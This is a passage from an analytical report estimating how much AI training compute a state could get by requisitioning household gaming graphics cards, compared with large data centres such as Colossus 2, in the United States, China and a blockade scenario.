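| 10,000 replicas (3%, 17%, 37%) = **usable for pretraining** | 65 | 16,000 | 361,000 | 70 | 19,000 | 517,000 |
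| FLOP in 100 days, rollouts | 5.6e24 | 2.4e26 | 2.5e27 | 6.1e24 | 2.9e26 | 3.6e27 |
| FLOP in 100 days, pretraining | 1.7e23 | 4.1e25 | 9.3e26 | 1.8e23 | 4.9e25 | 1.3e27 |

The FLOP figures assume that a data centre runs at 30% utilisation, so one H100e performs 2.6e21 FLOP in 100 days (1e15 FLOP per second × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds). In the central case, American homes could do a pretraining run with about twice as much compute as GPT-4's, or a twelfth as much as Grok 4's.

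The low and high cases assume that every input is at its worst or best at once, which is very unlikely. If the errors are independent, the likely range for pretraining is 1,500 to 59,000 H100e in the United States and 1,800 to 74,000 in China. For rollouts, it is 19,000 to 270,000 in the United States and 22,000 to 340,000 in China (own calculations). These ranges may be too narrow because some errors are correlated. For example, a population that supports the order would register more cards and leave them on for longer.

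The central figure for pretraining, 16,000 H100e, is probably a little optimistic. About 14 million American cards would take part, 6.5 million of them would have at least 12 GB of memory, and half of those would be on at any moment. Dividing these 3.2 million cards among 10,000 replicas gives 320 cards per replica, far more than anyone has linked in one chain. Using the relative utilisation of 0.4 guessed earlier for groups of 100 lowers the figure to about 11,000 H100e. Using a million small replicas would reduce it to 6,600 (own calculations).

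Training text could also run short. A replica of 320 such cards could hold a model of about 240 billion parameters. In 100 days of training that model, the fleet would process about 170 trillion tokens, over eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on (own calculation).

### How the results compare with the clusters

A comparison with national stocks requires each country's share of the world's AI chips. Customs records are a better source for this than ownership data, which can't provide those shares. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Applying those shares to the earlier world estimate of 27 to 41 million H100e gives 19 to 30 million for the United States and 2.7 to 4.1 million for China (own calculation).

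The Chinese share agrees with separate work on smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e of chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, which is also 10% of the 20.2 million H100e sold worldwide by then (own calculation). The true stock is probably somewhat smaller than these sales figures, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery and doesn't subtract retired ones.

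The table uses the middle of each range and the central case for the household cards (own calculations).

| Household cards compared with | H100e | Raw capacity | Usable for rollouts | Usable for pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cards: Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 142% | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| US cards: OpenAI's total, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 120% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| US cards: American AI chips | 24,500,000 | 9% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
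| Chinese cards: Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 169% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Chinese cards: OpenAI's total, December 2025 | 1,743,000 | 143% | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| Chinese cards: Alibaba Zhangbei | 130,000 | 1,923% | 86% | 15% |
| Chinese cards: Chinese AI chips | 3,400,000 | 74% | 3.3% | 0.6% |

American gamers own more raw computing power than the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, but the capacity they could supply for pretraining is only about a hundredth of the data centre's. At that rate, 100 days of work in 14 million homes would equal 26 hours at Colossus 2 (own calculation). The gamers' raw capacity is about 130 times their usable capacity for pretraining and 22 times their usable capacity for rollouts.

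The comparison with OpenAI is a year old, so it overstates the relative power of the home computers. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

China's result looks quite different because the country has so few AI chips. Its gaming cards have about three-quarters of the raw capacity of all its AI chips, and for rollouts they could nearly match Zhangbei, the largest Chinese site in Epoch's data. For pretraining, they would supply 19,000 H100e, the same as the first building Huawei opened at Horinger, which draws 42 megawatts.

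A data centre would also have to train the model on the rollouts. At the ratios of rollout to training hardware in INTELLECT-2 and *ECHO-2*, the Chinese cards would supply enough rollouts for 25,000 to 89,000 H100e of training hardware (own calculation). Zhangbei alone could provide that much.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one American input at a time and leaves the others at their central values (own calculations).

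| Input | Range | Usable for pretraining | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency with 10,000 replicas | 0.03–0.37 | 2,800–34,700 | 12.3 |
| Participation | 10%–50% | 6,400–31,900 | 5.0 |
| Relative utilisation | 0.3–0.9 | 8,000–23,900 | 3.0 |
| Hours | 0.3–0.8 | 9,600–25,500 | 2.7 |
| Raw capacity | 1.2–3.0 million | 9,100–22,800 | 2.5 |
| Capacity with enough memory | 0.4–0.95 | 9,100–21,600 | 2.4 |
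| Drop-outs | 0.5–0.95 | 9,400–17,800 | 1.9 |

Replica efficiency is the most important unknown in the pretraining estimate, and it also has the least evidence behind it, since the largest test used 128 replicas. One experiment with a few thousand replicas would improve the estimate much more than better counts of graphics cards. Replica efficiency doesn't apply to rollouts, and the other ratios stay the same, so participation becomes the most important unknown there.

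The range for participation is slightly too wide for pretraining, because extra replicas lower efficiency. Under Epoch's rule, raising participation from 25% to 50% would increase usable capacity to about 28,000 H100e rather than 31,900. The state could avoid the extra loss by enlarging its groups, but they would already be very large.

No single input changes the comparison with Colossus 2. Even the best value for replicas leaves the American fleet at 2.4% of that site.

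### What it would take to match one site

Matching Colossus 2 would require 70% of the raw capacity of all American gaming cards, even if the software lost nothing, every card had enough memory and every computer ran day and night. Under the same conditions, the central estimate of 25% participation would yield only 525,000 H100e, or 36% of Colossus 2's capacity. Closing the gap would take both better algorithms and more participating owners.

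The table gives the participation needed to match various targets (own calculations). In the "best discounts" case, raw capacity stays at its central value and everything else except participation takes its high value. A figure above 100% means the target is out of reach.

| Target | Pretraining, central discounts | Pretraining, best discounts | Rollouts, central discounts | Rollouts, best discounts |
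|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, with US cards | 2,315% | 292% | 393% | 108% |
| Colossus 2, with Chinese cards | 1,944% | 245% | 331% | 91% |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, with Chinese cards | 171% | 22% | 29% | 8% |
| Huawei Horinger, with Chinese cards | 107% | 13% | 18% | 5% |

The rollout targets at China's own sites are within reach. Matching Zhangbei would require 29% of owners to take part at the central discounts, slightly more than the 25% expected under compulsion. Matching Horinger would require 18%, which is near the top of the range for paid participation, so China might match it without compelling anyone.

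### How the ratio will change

The raw capacity of household cards is growing by about 11% to 19% a year, depending on sales, while that of the largest site has grown 3.3-fold a year. The table uses 15% annual growth for American cards and compares three paths for the largest site. The first continues the 3.3-fold growth. The second uses the slower rate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that the performance of leading systems had doubled every nine months, equivalent to growing 2.5-fold a year. The third includes only sites that Epoch AI already tracks. Figures in brackets are the raw capacity of the cards divided by that of the site (own calculations).

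| November | US cards (H100e) | Site, 3.3-fold a year | Site, 2.5-fold a year | Site, known projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.1 million | 1.5 million (1.4) | 1.5 million (1.4) | 1.5 million (1.4) |
| 2027 | 2.4 million | 4.9 million (0.5) | 3.7 million (0.65) | 2.0 million (1.2) |
| 2028 | 2.8 million | 16 million (0.17) | 9.4 million (0.3) | 4.5 million (0.6) |

Known projects give the most credible figure for 2027. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when a site called Goodnight would reach about 2 million H100e. It expected a return to the trend around the end of that year, but it has since lowered its figure for the Cedar Rapids site, which makes that return less certain. Known projects may understate the figure for late 2028, because a site that takes two years to build might only now be starting construction.

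On any of these paths, the largest site overtakes all American gaming cards in raw capacity by early 2028. This would happen in spring 2027 if the trend continues, or in early 2028 with Meta's Hyperion if it opens on time. In September 2024, the cards had about 15 times the raw capacity of the largest site (own calculation, assuming the same 15% growth), so there was more reason to take household hardware seriously then.

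If the trend holds and the discounts stay the same, the capacity usable for pretraining would fall from 1.1% of the largest site's capacity to about 0.4% in a year and 0.1% in two. Better methods could slow that decline, but only temporarily. The discounts other than participation now leave 3% of raw capacity, so eliminating them all would multiply the result by 33. At present rates, growth in the largest site would offset that gain in a little over three years (own calculations).

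The gap between civilian hardware and the total stock of AI chips is also widening. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs, almost the combined raw capacity of all gaming cards in the United States.

### Taking over data centres instead

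A government that can requisition household hardware would usually do better to requisition data centres. The 16,000 H100e that American homes could supply for pretraining is less than a thousandth of the AI chips in the country. The government would also deal with a few companies instead of 14 million owners. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier training run, even one spread across several locations.

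Data centres also lose less efficiency than homes when a state links them. If the government linked 20 data centres and each trained one replica, their efficiency would fall by a factor of 1.8 under Epoch's rule, compared with a factor of 6 for 10,000 groups of homes (own calculation).

The one real advantage of household cards is that they add to the country's computing power, whereas seizing a data centre takes capacity from its existing customers. But some existing uses would be easy to give up in an emergency. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google and Meta run much of their AI hardware to rank content and choose advertisements. Epoch AI also suggests that a significant part of the world's AI computing power could be idle for long periods, though it doesn't measure how much. If only 1% of American AI chips were idle, they would provide 245,000 H100e, about 15 times what the homes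 could (own calculation).

The most detailed estimate of what consolidation could achieve is from July 2025. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, imagined a US government project that pools private computing power and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did. They concluded that it could have about 27 million H100e and perform around 3e29 FLOP in 100 days by the end of 2027. They got there in two ways:

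- They took Apollo's peak of 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year, for three years. If 80% of the money goes to hardware, a dollar buys 30% more speed each year, and the chips run 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, this pays for a run of 1.2e29 FLOP.
- They extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue and assumed that the American share of AI chips would stay the same. This gave the 27 million H100e.

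At 40% utilisation and 8 bits, however, 27 million H100e would perform only about 1.8e29 FLOP in 100 days (own calculation). That is closer to the 2e29 FLOP in Berg and Ho's introduction than to the 3e29 in their detailed calculation. At the 30% utilisation and 16 bits assumed here for home computers, the same chips would perform 7e28 FLOP, about 1,700 times the central result for American homes.

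Berg and Ho assumed that money and political support would be plentiful, and examined whether one location could get enough electricity. Their figure of 7.4 gigawatts looks low, because it requires more than three times as many H100e per megawatt as Colossus 2 has. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the computing hardware alone would need about 23 gigawatts (own calculation). One of their options for getting the electricity was to requisition nearby power plants under the Defense Production Act, but the Act no longer allows the government to requisition property. They also warned that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that money can't shorten the test runs before such a large jump in scale.

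Their chip count, however, now looks low. If the United States already has 19 to 30 million H100e, it may have reached their figure for the end of 2027 about a year early, without a national project. Those chips are spread across many sites and used for other work, so a government would contribute mainly by consolidating them. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the computing power of the largest project by four or five.

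### Whether large firms would keep their lead

Kryś and colleagues argue that even rapid improvements in methods for training AI across home computers won't change who leads. Large companies can adopt the same methods, and they still have far more chips. They can also afford the very fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

The field's history supports their point about the methods, since Google DeepMind developed DiLoCo. Epoch AI adds that Google DeepMind and Meta have done much of the research on decentralised training, partly to use older hardware and cope with failures.

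Large firms would gain less from each improvement than homes would, though. If the replica penalty vanished, the American home fleet would go from 16,000 to 94,000 H100e for pretraining, almost a sixfold gain. Twenty linked data centres would gain a factor of 1.8, and a single site would gain nothing. Colossus 2 would then have 16 times the capacity of the homes, down from 93 times (own calculations). Equal access to the methods would therefore narrow the firms' lead, which would survive because they have more hardware.

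Kryś and colleagues wrote about voluntary projects in a market where large firms still had working data centres. They distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several distant pools of chips, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes chips and nobody is in charge. A requisition would put a community's hardware under a single organisation's control. Whether their argument applies to a requisition depends on what has happened to the state's own data centres.

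China is the obvious example of a state cut off from AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A full cut-off would also stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad, which Epoch AI notes current American rules generally permit.

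But a cut-off would not remove the chips already in the country. Alibaba, Huawei and Envision could link the four largest known Chinese sites using the same methods as a home network. With each site treated as one replica, the linked sites would have about 238,000 H100e, more than twelve times what Chinese homes could offer for pretraining (own calculation). Kryś and colleagues' argument therefore also holds inside a blockaded country.

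Rollouts are a better use of home hardware in this case. Assuming Nvidia sold 10 million H100e in 2026, Huawei's output would be under 400,000. Chinese homes could supply 112,000 H100e for rollouts, equal to at least three months of Huawei's production (own calculation). That would be worth having if nothing else was available. The benefit would shrink over time, because the same cut-off would probably stop imports of new gaming cards, and about a fifth of the fleet goes out of use each year.

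An enemy would have to destroy almost all of a state's data centres before homes could supply more computing power than those that survived. For rollouts, this would happen only after the United States had lost 99.6% of its AI chips, or China about 97%. For pretraining, the thresholds are above 99.9% and 99% (own calculations). An attack on that scale would probably also damage the power stations and internet links that homes need. At least one data centre would also have to survive to train on the rollouts.

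Collecting cards would make more sense than leaving them in homes. A million of the fastest cards in one hall would provide about 62,000 H100e, four times what 14 million cards in American homes could contribute to pretraining. The hall would be an easy target, though, so a state that expected further attacks might divide the cards among many small buildings and accept some loss of efficiency.

Suppose a state with few AI chips of its own has 50 million people, 15% of whom own a gaming card. Those 7.5 million cards have a raw capacity of 285,000 H100e. Compulsory use at the central discounts would yield about 13,000 H100e for rollouts and 3,100 for pretraining, since a smaller fleet needs fewer replicas. Over 100 days, the pretraining capacity would provide 8e24 FLOP, less than half the estimate for GPT-4 but 17 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B (own calculations). Foreign firms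 would remain far ahead, as Kryś and colleagues expect, but the state might only want a usable model that no foreign company could switch off.

Buying the chips would still be cheaper for the government. At $30,000 each, 3,100 H100s cost about $93 million, not counting servers and a building, and the government would not have to send orders to nearly two million owners. Using home cards would be better only if no one would sell or rent the country the chips.
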